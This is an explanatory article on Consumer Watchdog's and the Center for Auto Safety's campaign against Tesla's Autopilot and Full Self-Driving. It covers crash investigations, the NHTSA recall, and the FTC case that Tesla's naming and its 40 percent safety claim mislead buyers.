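# Consumer Watchdog's campaign against Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving marketing

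## Tesla's driver-assistance products, the two groups and the three regulators

Consumer Watchdog is a California consumer group that has campaigned since 2016 against the driver-assistance software in Tesla's cars. It first argued that the software was unsafe, and from 2018 it also argued that Tesla's product names and advertising led buyers to think the cars could drive themselves. Consumer Watchdog and a second group, the Center for Auto Safety, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to act against the marketing. The DMV brought its own case and found in December 2025 that Tesla had broken state law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly. Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and so avoided a 30-day licence suspension, as the department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective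 Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The department's account of the case doesn't mention either group.

### What the products do

Autopilot was Tesla's basic package for years. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, described its two main parts in a crash report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a speed that the driver sets, brakes to keep its distance from a slower vehicle ahead, and speeds up again once the lane clears. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. The driver still had to watch the road, decide whether it suited the system, and step in whenever the car failed to react to something. The sensors in cars from 2015 and 2016 could not reliably detect traffic crossing from the side, so those cars could easily fail to react to it.

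Full Self-Driving (FSD) does much more. On its support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla lists lane changes, left and right turns, intersections, roundabouts, highway exits and parking, on any type of road including city streets. The driver's duties remain nearly the same. Tesla holds the driver responsible for the car's speed and control at all times, and the owner's manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, requires a fully attentive driver who can act immediately. Both sides of the later dispute appear close together on the support page, where Tesla promises a car "able to drive itself almost anywhere" under active supervision but also says the features do not make the car autonomous.

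The names have changed more often than the division of labour between car and driver:

- 2014: Autopilot. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, compared it with the autopilot of an aircraft in an interview that October, a remark the two groups later quoted against Tesla in the Center for Auto Safety's *Request for Investigation of Illegal, Misleading and Dangerous Statements* (2018), their joint letter to the DMV.
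- 2016: Full Self-Driving Capability, which Tesla sold alongside an "Enhanced Autopilot".
- 2024: Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in place of "FSD Beta", the name of the test version. InsideEVs thought this about as clear as Tesla could get without giving up "Full Self-Driving" altogether.
- Early 2026: Tesla ended Autopilot as a package in the United States. New cars come with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and no lane keeping, according to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*.
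- March 2026: "Navigate on Autopilot" became "Navigate on Autosteer", a change of name only, as EVXL reported in *Tesla Renames Navigate on Autopilot and FSD Computer in Software Update 2026.2.9* (2026).
- Spring 2026: "Self-Driving" replaced "Autopilot" on the car's own screen, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*.
- October 2026: "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. The American website kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", as Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) noted.

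The European change followed a complaint much like the one in California. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Germany's transport ministry called the FSD name misleading because the system does not take over the whole driving task and the driver remains fully responsible. American buyers could still subscribe to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month. The on-screen change of spring 2026 replaced a word that the DMV had found misleading in advertisements with one that, if anything, claims more.

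### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators classify these systems on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. The system controls either speed or steering at Level 1 and both at once at Level 2, but at both levels the driver must keep watching the road. From Level 3 up, the system watches the road while it is engaged, although a Level 3 driver must be ready to take over when the car alerts them. Levels 4 and 5 need no driver on standby, but Level 4 works only under set conditions, while Level 5 works everywhere.

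Suppose a car is traveling at 65 mph on a highway with its driving automation engaged, and a ladder falls off a pickup truck about six seconds ahead. At Level 2, the driver must be watching the road, see the ladder, and brake or steer if the car does not. The car may give no warning, because its sensors may not have detected the ladder. At Level 3, the driver could be reading an email, because the system is responsible for detecting the ladder and either responding to it or alerting the driver in time to take over.

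The scale measures who has to watch the road, not how well the car drives, so FSD is at the same level as Autopilot even though it can handle far more. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reported in August that the system remained at Level 2, with the driver responsible even when the software did nearly all the driving. According to Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026), Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only by adding those cars to its Robotaxi fleet, which runs inside mapped zones.

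California's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle covers Levels 3, 4 and 5 but not Level 2. Under the state's rules, an autonomous vehicle can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". The definition expressly excludes driver assistance, meaning technology that helps a driver without replacing one. Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) both count as driver assistance.

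### The two groups

Consumer Watchdog was founded in 1985 and works on insurance rates, health care, energy, privacy and cars. John Simpson, a former journalist who directed its privacy and technology project, spoke for it when the deception complaint went to the DMV in 2018. Jamie Court, Carmen Balber and Adam Scow also signed or spoke for the group during the campaign. The Center for Auto Safety, founded in 1970 and based in Washington, is more specialised. It became known for its work on airbags, recall repairs and the "lemon laws" that protect buyers of faulty cars. Jason Levine was its executive director in 2018.

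Consumer Watchdog pressed the federal vehicle-safety regulator over the safety of Autopilot in 2016. The two groups partnered later, to accuse Tesla of deception. They filed a joint complaint with the FTC in May 2018, and the letter to the DMV followed a week later, on 30 May. The groups did not object to driver assistance itself. In the press release that Consumer Watchdog issued with the letter, Simpson granted that Tesla's technology "could enhance safety" if the company marketed it accurately, but charged that it was killing people instead. Levine accused Tesla of exaggerating what Autopilot could do and putting profit ahead of its customers' safety.

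### What each regulator can do

The FTC polices what companies tell consumers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices, and the agency treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice or conduct. The agency does not have to show that a crash occurred or that any particular buyer was deceived. It can order a company to stop the practice, but it has no duty to act on complaints from the public, so the groups could not force it to open a case.

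The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the car itself. It writes federal safety standards, investigates defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk, and can seek a recall when it finds one. Its standards tend to come late. As the NTSB explained, manufacturers design and test new technology and decide when to sell it, and NHTSA may write a standard once the technology has matured. Electronic stability control, which helps a car keep its grip, appeared on new cars in the 1990s but became compulsory on all new light vehicles only in September 2011. NHTSA's September 2016 policy on automated vehicles concentrated on Levels 3 to 5 and gave no performance guidance specific to Level 2. That left investigating defects and seeking recalls as the agency's main way to regulate Autopilot.

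The California DMV has more direct power over Tesla, but only within California. It licenses car manufacturers and dealers, and Tesla needs both licences because it makes cars and sells them itself. Since 2018 the department's regulations have also barred manufacturers from describing a vehicle as autonomous unless it meets the state's definition. To act against a licence holder, the department opens a case by filing a formal pleading called an accusation. An administrative law judge then hears the evidence and writes a proposed decision, which the department may adopt or change. The department may also stay a penalty, which means suspending it temporarily or permanently.

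### The Williston crash

Much of the campaign stems from a crash on 7 May 2016. Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Ohio, was driving a 2015 Tesla Model S east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on, when an oncoming tractor-trailer turned left across his lanes. Neither Brown nor the car braked. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, and the impact sheared off its roof and killed Brown. The afternoon was clear and the road was dry, and the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other.

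Investigators found from the car's records that Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car detected Brown's hands on the steering wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about one percent of the time. (The groups' 2018 letter gives 37.5 minutes and about 30 seconds.) The longest stretch without hands detected lasted nearly six minutes. The instrument panel displayed seven messages to hold the wheel, six of them followed by a chime. Brown's last input was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, nine above the limit, a little under two minutes before the collision.

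The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design had let Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's own warnings.

In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The software did not enforce this, so Brown could switch on Autopilot on a highway with ordinary junctions and private driveways. The car checked the driver's attention by sensing turning force on the steering wheel, and the weight of resting hands was enough to register. Above 45 mph, it waited between one and five minutes before its first warning. The NTSB called this a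 poor way to judge engagement, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It recommended that makers of Level 2 cars restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for and find a better way to sense whether the driver was paying attention.

In July 2016, well before the NTSB reported, the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2016) called on Tesla to rename Autopilot and to disable its automatic steering until the car could confirm that the driver's hands stayed on the wheel. Tesla answered that owners had driven 130 million miles on Autopilot with one confirmed death. One death is too few to establish a rate, and Tesla did not address what the name led drivers to believe. In September 2016 Tesla shortened some of the intervals before a warning. It also made Autosteer turn off after three warnings and stay off for an hour or until the driver restarted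 the car. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

NHTSA opened a defect investigation in June 2016 covering 43,781 cars and closed it in January 2017, according to its summary, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). It found no defect in Autopilot or the automatic emergency braking, and no incident in which either had failed to perform as designed. This does not contradict the NTSB's finding. NHTSA was looking for a fault, and emergency braking across the industry was not yet designed to handle a truck crossing the car's path. The NTSB asked why a driver had stopped paying attention, and attributed this partly to a system that was working as Tesla intended.

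The NTSB's Williston investigation supports the groups' case against Tesla's marketing less than their 2018 letter suggests. The letter opens by blaming two deaths on Tesla's deception of consumers and cites the investigation in the next sentence. The NTSB did conclude that Brown's use of Autopilot pointed to overreliance and a poor understanding of its limits, but it could not determine why he was inattentive. It could establish only that he either did not know of the manual's guidance or did not heed it. None of its thirteen findings concerns the name Autopilot or Tesla's advertising.

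## The demand that Autopilot be disabled or recalled

Consumer Watchdog has complained both that Tesla's software is unsafe, whatever the company calls it, and that Tesla's description of it misleads buyers. Either complaint could be true without the other. The first calls for a repair or a ban, while the second calls for different wording. The group's first letter to Tesla, in July 2016, made both complaints, but its demands concerned the product.

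### Three letters in July 2016

On 7 July 2016, a week after Tesla publicly acknowledged the Williston crash, Jamie Court, Carmen Balber and John Simpson wrote to Elon Musk. They asked him to disable Autopilot on every Tesla until the company could prove it safe, or at least until NHTSA released the full results of its investigation. If Tesla brought Autopilot back, they wanted the company to accept liability for anything that went wrong while it was on. Consumer Watchdog pointed out in its press release that Volvo and Mercedes had already promised this for their own self-driving technology. The group also objected to Tesla's releasing Autopilot as a "beta", an unfinished version that users help to test. The three wrote that this might be acceptable for email but was "unconscionable" for a system that could kill.

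The group made the liability demand because it thought Tesla habitually blamed others. Tesla had attributed a collision with a parked truck in Virginia to driver error. Of the Williston crash, it said there was no evidence that Autopilot had failed to operate "as designed and as described to users". That reply misses the group's point, because a system can work as designed and still be unsafe.

The second letter, on 18 July, went to Musk and Mark Rosekind, the head of NHTSA. Court wrote it with Joan Claybrook, a former head of the agency. They made a milder demand on Autopilot, asking Tesla to update the software so that it required the driver's hands on the wheel. They repeated the call for liability and asked NHTSA to replace voluntary guidelines with enforceable standards. They also wanted guards along the sides of truck trailers to stop cars from sliding underneath. To publicise these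 demands, Consumer Watchdog (2016) sent a large white truck with a sign reading "Tesla Don't Hit Me!" around the San Francisco hotel where Rosekind was due to speak.

Rosekind said NHTSA could not "stand idly by while we wait for the perfect". He had attributed 94 percent of crashes to human error, and if machines could prevent many of those, delay would mean more deaths. Claybrook, Balber, Simpson and Clarence Ditlow, then executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, answered him on 28 July, so the two groups were already working together nearly two years before their FTC complaint. The four called Rosekind's choice a "false dichotomy", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Robot Car Technology Requires Thorough Testing, Enforceable Safety Standards*. They were not asking for perfection, but they wanted to know why NHTSA allowed "demonstrably dangerous technology" on the road with no minimum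 standard, and why it had not sought a recall or at least asked Tesla to rename Autopilot "pilot assist" during the investigation.

Nasr reported in *Consumer Advocates Reprimand NHTSA for Response to Fatal Tesla Crash* that the four also asked for the data behind the 94 percent. Even an accurate figure would not have helped Rosekind much here, because it measures how often people err, not whether a person supervising Autopilot errs less. A crash in which the supervisor stopped watching would tend to count as human error too.

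### The sensors and the missing standard

Together, the letters argue that Autopilot's sensors miss hazards a driver would see, and that the system lulls drivers, who are supposed to catch those hazards, into leaving the driving to the car. They add that no federal standard required Tesla to fix either problem before selling the system. They conclude that regulators should take Autopilot off the road, or at least make Tesla change it, until the company can prove it safe.

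The first premise is true, though the groups probably had the cause wrong. They said that Autopilot could not tell a white truck from a bright sky, which was close to Tesla's own early explanation. NHTSA gave a different one when it closed its investigation in January 2017. Tesla's emergency braking worked only if the camera and radar both detected the same obstacle. The camera's software was trained to recognise vehicles from images of their rear ends, and the radar was set to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the Tesla, so neither was suited to detecting a trailer from the side, whatever its colour. In NHTSA's track tests, neither a 2015 Model S nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. The dozen manufacturers that NHTSA surveyed all had the same limitation, which made it a weak reason to recall only Teslas.

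NHTSA's tests also weaken part of the argument about standards. The groups were right that no federal regulator had reviewed Autopilot for safety and that emergency braking rested on a voluntary agreement among manufacturers. NHTSA had rejected a request for a braking standard, and the groups thought one might have prevented Brown's death. But a standard in force by 2016 would presumably have required what cars could then do, which was to avoid running into the vehicle ahead. A rule confining Autosteer to the roads it was designed for, as the NTSB later recommended, would have helped Brown more, because he could not have switched it on where he crashed.

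### Why NHTSA closed its first investigation

Consumer Watchdog and NHTSA disagreed in 2017 about the second premise, that drivers stop paying attention. The agency calculated that Brown should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds, and it described distraction of that length as uncommon but foreseeable. Foreseeability matters legally because NHTSA, citing a 1975 ruling in a case against General Motors, accepted that misuse by owners can amount to a safety defect if a manufacturer could reasonably have expected it.

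NHTSA therefore ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had planned for. The company's engineers had considered that a driver might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's safeguards addressed any unreasonable risk this posed. It pointed to the warnings in the manual and on the screen, the check for hands on the wheel, and the lockout, added in September 2016, for drivers who ignored repeated warnings. It treated the name "Autopilot" as outside the investigation. It also wrote that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

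Simpson objected in an email that NHTSA had "blamed the human, rather than the technology and Tesla's aggressive marketing". *U.S. Ends Probe Of Fatal Tesla Crash; No Recall*, a news article that Consumer Watchdog reposted, includes the email. It also reports that NHTSA's spokesman said the lockout had nothing to do with the federal investigation. The lockout was the closest thing to the hands-on-wheel software that Court and Claybrook had requested two months before Tesla introduced it, but there is no evidence that their letter prompted the change.

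Musk publicised a different part of NHTSA's report, which found that the cars' crash rate fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. That figure covered all driving, not just driving on Autopilot. He also argued more broadly that Autopilot made drivers safer. If Autopilot did so despite its blind spots, disabling it would lead to more deaths, and the few crashes the group cited could not prove otherwise. But Tesla needed a reliable crash rate to support this argument, and in 2024 NHTSA found large gaps in the company's data. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the crashes Tesla learned of through its cars' transmissions were mostly those in which an airbag or similar device had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police report. The dispute has since moved to FSD. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office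 of Senator Markey (2026) called the analysis behind Tesla's claim that FSD is far safer than human driving "weak and misleading".

### The 2021 investigation and the recall

NHTSA opened a new investigation into Autopilot on 13 August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working. Seventeen people were hurt and one died, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). The investigation covered about 765,000 cars, almost all that Tesla had sold in the United States since the start of the 2014 model year, according to Krisher's *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles* (Associated Press, 2021).

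Court welcomed the news. In a Consumer Watchdog statement, he accused Tesla of treating customers "like guinea pigs" and urged NHTSA to find out how much the company had known. He said the cars' cameras and radar mistook signs, vehicles "and even the moon" for things that were not there. He also blamed Tesla for leaving out lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and said the choice had killed some of its customers.

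The complaint about phantom objects has not led to a recall. NHTSA spent four years investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, which such errors could cause, and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In the Autopilot investigation, the agency based its case on drivers' attention.

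NHTSA's investigators reviewed 956 crashes and kept 467 as relevant, according to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). In 145 of these, the car had left a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. These 211 included all 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, in circumstances closely resembling the Williston crash.

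For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been in view:

| Time in view before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

Of the drivers whose responses investigators could reconstruct, 82 percent either did not brake or braked only in the last second. Yet these drivers had passed Tesla's own test of whether they were paying attention.

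A sample of crashes cannot show how often drivers caught the system's mistakes in time, so it does not settle whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA instead based its finding on the system's design. It compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did a great deal and was easy to switch on. For example, Autosteer turned off if the driver adjusted the steering by hand, while competitors' systems let the driver steer and then resumed, which kept the driver involved. The evidence supported Consumer Watchdog's position on driver attention, and NHTSA had in effect reversed its 2017 judgment that Tesla's safeguards were enough.

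Tesla did not accept the analysis but agreed to a recall "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The recall was a software update for 2,031,220 cars. The update made the visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and it suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive. About 99 percent of the cars had the update by January 2026, based on the totals in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

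The recall did far less than Consumer Watchdog had asked for in 2016. Autopilot stayed available, even on ordinary roads. Instead of pledging to accept liability, Tesla restated in the recall filing that the driver is responsible for the car's movement. The recall also set no standard for other manufacturers. It came closest to meeting the request for hands-on-wheel software, but NHTSA's crash findings support the NTSB's criticism of the steering-wheel check and suggest that the group had asked for too little. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated vehicles, doubts that any monitoring can keep drivers attentive. A driver can face the road but be mentally "a million miles away", she told Krisher (2024) in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*. If she is right, the remaining options are to restrict where the system works or to switch it off, as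 the group first proposed.

### Whether the fix worked

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened an inquiry into the recall the same day. Tesla had reported 20 further crashes, and the agency's first tests of updated cars had raised concerns, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that, with the driver-facing camera covered, testers could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The fix also included a sharper slowdown to alert drivers when Autopilot disengaged, but drivers had to turn it on and could turn it off again.

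Twenty crashes, none with a recorded injury, are too few to prove that the update failed. The optional slowdown is harder to defend, because the drivers who most need it may be the least likely to look for the setting. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had tried to do "the least possible". Michael Brooks, by then executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, asked why a car that can detect it is somewhere Autopilot was not designed for still lets the driver engage it. Krisher (2024) reported in *US probes whether Tesla Autopilot recall did enough* that Brooks thought NHTSA could seek fines and further fixes. No finding from the inquiry has surfaced, and it is unclear whether it was still open in December 2026.

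### Full Self-Driving under investigation

Digital Dealer noted that Tesla had already recalled more than 360,000 cars in February 2023 because their FSD software might increase the risk of a crash. Two later investigations examine whether the 2016 argument applies to the newer product.

The sensor premise has more support than Court's remark about the moon. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, airborne dust or similar conditions may have impaired the cameras. NHTSA reported in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that, in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not recognise the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. By Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026, NHTSA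 upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The case now covers 3.2 million cars, according to Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026).

The other investigation, PE25012, concerns cars that break traffic law with FSD engaged. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025 for about 2.88 million cars, citing 58 incidents that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the incidents involved running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Several happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. NHTSA is asking whether FSD sometimes acts too abruptly for even an attentive driver to react, whereas drivers in the Autopilot cases usually had time to react but did not. If FSD does act that abruptly, better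 driver monitoring would not be enough, and Tesla's standard reply that the driver is responsible would be much weaker.

By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) to Tesla. In January 2026 Tesla asked for more time because its staff still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA extended the deadline for most of the answers to 23 February, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Electrek reported in March 2026 that the investigation was still running. Its status in December 2026 is unconfirmed, and no recall is known to have resulted.

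## The argument that Tesla's marketing deceives

In 2017 NHTSA's investigators treated the name "Autopilot" as outside the scope of their case. On 23 May 2018 the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog complained to the FTC about the name, Tesla's advertising and Elon Musk's public statements. They wrote to the agency's chairman, Joseph Simons, that Tesla had made it reasonable for owners to believe a car with Autopilot could drive itself. In the groups' press release that day, John Simpson said Tesla had "deceptively hyped its technology", starting with the name (Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, 2018).

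The Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog wrote to Simons again on 25 July 2019. By then a third driver had died, Musk had made further claims, and researchers had tested how the public understood the name. In their *Renewed Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising* (2019), the groups asked for the same investigation and complained that the FTC's failure to pursue the matter was endangering people.

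### The FTC's test and the groups' argument

The FTC's policy statement (1983) explains how the agency decides whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The agency presumes that safety claims matter to consumers.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false meaning. But the FTC generally leaves alone exaggeration that nobody takes seriously, and a company is not liable for outlandish misreadings. The agency's example is a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

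The groups' case has four premises:

1. Tesla stated or implied that its cars could drive themselves.
2. Reasonable buyers believed it.
3. Because they believed it, they watched the road less.
4. Some of them died as a result.

The fourth premise has the weakest evidence. The groups conceded in 2019 that there was "no way to know exactly" what the three dead drivers were doing just before they crashed. Yet both letters open with the deaths, which the FTC would not have had to prove. The first two premises and the presumption about safety would nearly be enough to make the case.

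### What Tesla showed and what Musk said

In May 2018 Tesla's Autopilot page carried the headline "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars". Read literally, this promised only the equipment, with self-driving to come later. But Jalopnik's *Consumer Group Says Tesla's Autopilot Is 'Deceptive,' Calls For Investigation* pointed out that less savvy customers might think the car could already drive itself.

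The video further down the page is harder to defend. It showed a Tesla driving through a suburb and began with the words "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", followed by the claim that the car was driving itself. No car that Tesla sold could safely be used that way.

By July 2019 Tesla had changed the headline to "Future of Driving" and described full self-driving as "in the future". In smaller type, it said that current features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The disclaimer was clear, but the video was still there, and under the FTC's policy a correction in small type may not be enough. Tesla's best defence is that the video showed where the technology was going. According to the Los Angeles Times, Tesla had also warned on the page in 2018 that nobody knew when each self-driving function would arrive.

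Musk's conduct is stronger evidence. In December 2018 he drove a Model 3 on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* with the journalist Lesley Stahl beside him. He switched on Autopilot, rested his hands on his stomach and said, "Not doing anything. No hands. No feet." The owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. Few viewers will have read the manual, and those who had could see Tesla's chief executive ignoring it. However, the broadcast came too late to influence the drivers who died in 2016 and March 2018, and nothing shows that the driver who died in March 2019 saw it.

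A month after the broadcast, Musk told investors on an earnings call that Tesla already had "full self-driving capability on highways", but Autopilot was a Level 2 system on highways, as it was everywhere else.

### The name

The groups argued that the name "Autopilot" is itself misleading, because Americans associate the word with the system that safely flies airline passengers. Musk himself had compared Tesla's system to aircraft autopilot in 2014. The groups added that aircraft autopilots must meet strict federal requirements and that the pilots who use them have extensive training, while Tesla's system and its drivers faced no comparable requirements.

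The name "Autopilot" may mislead buyers even though it describes Tesla's product rather well. An aircraft autopilot also holds a course while a person supervises and stays responsible. The groups partly concede this when they point to pilots' training, since pilots would need little training if the system did not need them. But the FTC's test is what an ordinary buyer understands, and most people know autopilots only as passengers, who never see the pilot at work.

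The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, tested what the names of driver-assistance systems convey. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports the nationally representative telephone survey from 2018, in which interviewers asked 2,005 drivers which behaviours would be safe while a system was on. Each driver answered for two of five Level 2 product names, chosen at random, without being told the car brands or what the systems did. Because the names were assigned at random and about 800 people answered for each, large differences in the answers probably came from the names themselves.

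In a survey described in IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 percent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with 33 percent or fewer for any other name. Six percent thought it would be fine to nap, compared with 3 percent for the other names. For every behaviour in the survey, more respondents thought it was safe with "Autopilot" than with any other name.

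The comparison also shows how much confusion Tesla did not cause. Up to a third of drivers thought hands-off driving was safe under names such as "Traffic Jam Assist" or "Super Cruise", so the difference that the word "Autopilot" made was at least 15 percentage points, not 48. (For Super Cruise the answer was less mistaken, because Cadillac's system watched the driver's eyes and did not require hands on the wheel.)

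Few of the people surveyed had experience with such systems. The FTC considers how a claim affects its target audience, and Tesla's actual buyers would have seen the website, talked to the company's staff and perhaps taken a test drive. The survey also measured what people thought was safe, not what they did. Still, it is the best evidence for the groups' second premise. The FTC requires only that a significant minority of reasonable buyers be misled, not most of them.

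The groups' weaker evidence for the same premise included news headlines that called Teslas self-driving, one of them from NPR. They argued that if Tesla could fool journalists, it could fool anyone, but this proves little because headline writers shorten things. A better point was that Tesla sells directly to the public, so shoppers hear about Autopilot from its employees and never from an independent dealer. The FTC considers, among other things, whether buyers have another source for what an advertisement leaves out.

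### The claim of 40 percent fewer crashes

On 30 March 2018, after a Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in California and its driver died, Tesla wrote that the U.S. government had found Autopilot "to reduce crash rates by as much as 40%". The figure came from NHTSA's 2017 report. The agency had compared the rate of airbag-deployment crashes per mile driven before and after Tesla installed Autosteer in each car. Dezeen reported that the rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles.

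Even with perfect data, this comparison could not isolate Autopilot's effect, since NHTSA counted all miles, not just those driven on Autopilot. The cars also got automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, so those features were present for all of the later miles but only some of the earlier ones. NHTSA could have compared the same models without Autopilot over the same period, but it had asked Tesla only for data on cars that had the package. In May 2018 the agency said it had not assessed Autopilot's effectiveness, as the groups pointed out in both letters.

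The data were also incomplete. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland statistics firm, sued the Department of Transportation to get them and received them in November 2018, 641 days after its first request. Its 2019 report, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, showed that more than half of the cars had no recorded mileage for when Autosteer was installed. NHTSA had counted the missing miles as zero.

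| Mileage records | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage at installation known | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Gap between last reading before and first reading after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| First reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading around installation; NHTSA assumed Autosteer was there from the start | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
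| All cars, including 135 with other gaps | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

Leaving out miles makes a crash rate look higher, and the missing miles mostly affected the "before" rate. The third and fourth rows include 18 crashes from before installation but no miles from that period. Removing those crashes would lower the "before" rate from 1.33 to 1.05 crashes per million miles and reduce the improvement from 39 percent to about 22 percent. The cars in the second row add to the distortion because their unrecorded miles total 2.6 times the "before" miles that NHTSA counted for them.

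Only the 5,714 cars in the first row had complete records. Their crash rate rose 59 percent after Autosteer arrived, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles.

That does not show that Autosteer causes crashes. The row covers only 13 percent of the cars and 96 crashes, and the comparison has the same problem with other safety features as NHTSA's. Quality Control Systems Corp. had its own doubts about the records because, in its statistical model, cars with more miles were less likely to have had a crash, the opposite of what one would expect. The firm also cited insurance data that mildly favor Autopilot. Teslas with it enabled had 13 percent fewer collision claims, but no significant difference in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property. NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the firm's report and would comment "as appropriate".

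The groups could have made more use of the reanalysis, but their July 2019 letter, which came out five months after it, did not mention it. They objected that correlation is not causation, but accepted that Teslas with Autopilot crashed less often than those without, a comparison NHTSA had not made.

Tesla's 40 percent claim arguably fits the FTC's test better than the name "Autopilot" does, because it was an explicit statement about safety and its meaning is clear without a survey. NHTSA had reported only that crash rates fell after installation, but Tesla presented this as a government finding that Autopilot had caused the fall. That weakens any defense that Tesla was just repeating a regulator's number, as does the fact that Tesla had supplied the mileage data, which had gaps.

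FSD now faces similar complaints. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) objected that Tesla's safety claims relied on comparing different kinds of crash outcomes, and on comparing new Teslas with the entire U.S. fleet, much of which is older.

### Whether drivers were deceived at the wheel

In response to the 2018 complaint, a Tesla spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that customer feedback showed "a very clear understanding of what Autopilot is" and how to use it. The statement included no figures. It could be true without contradicting the IIHS survey, because owners may learn after buying the car what shoppers do not yet know.

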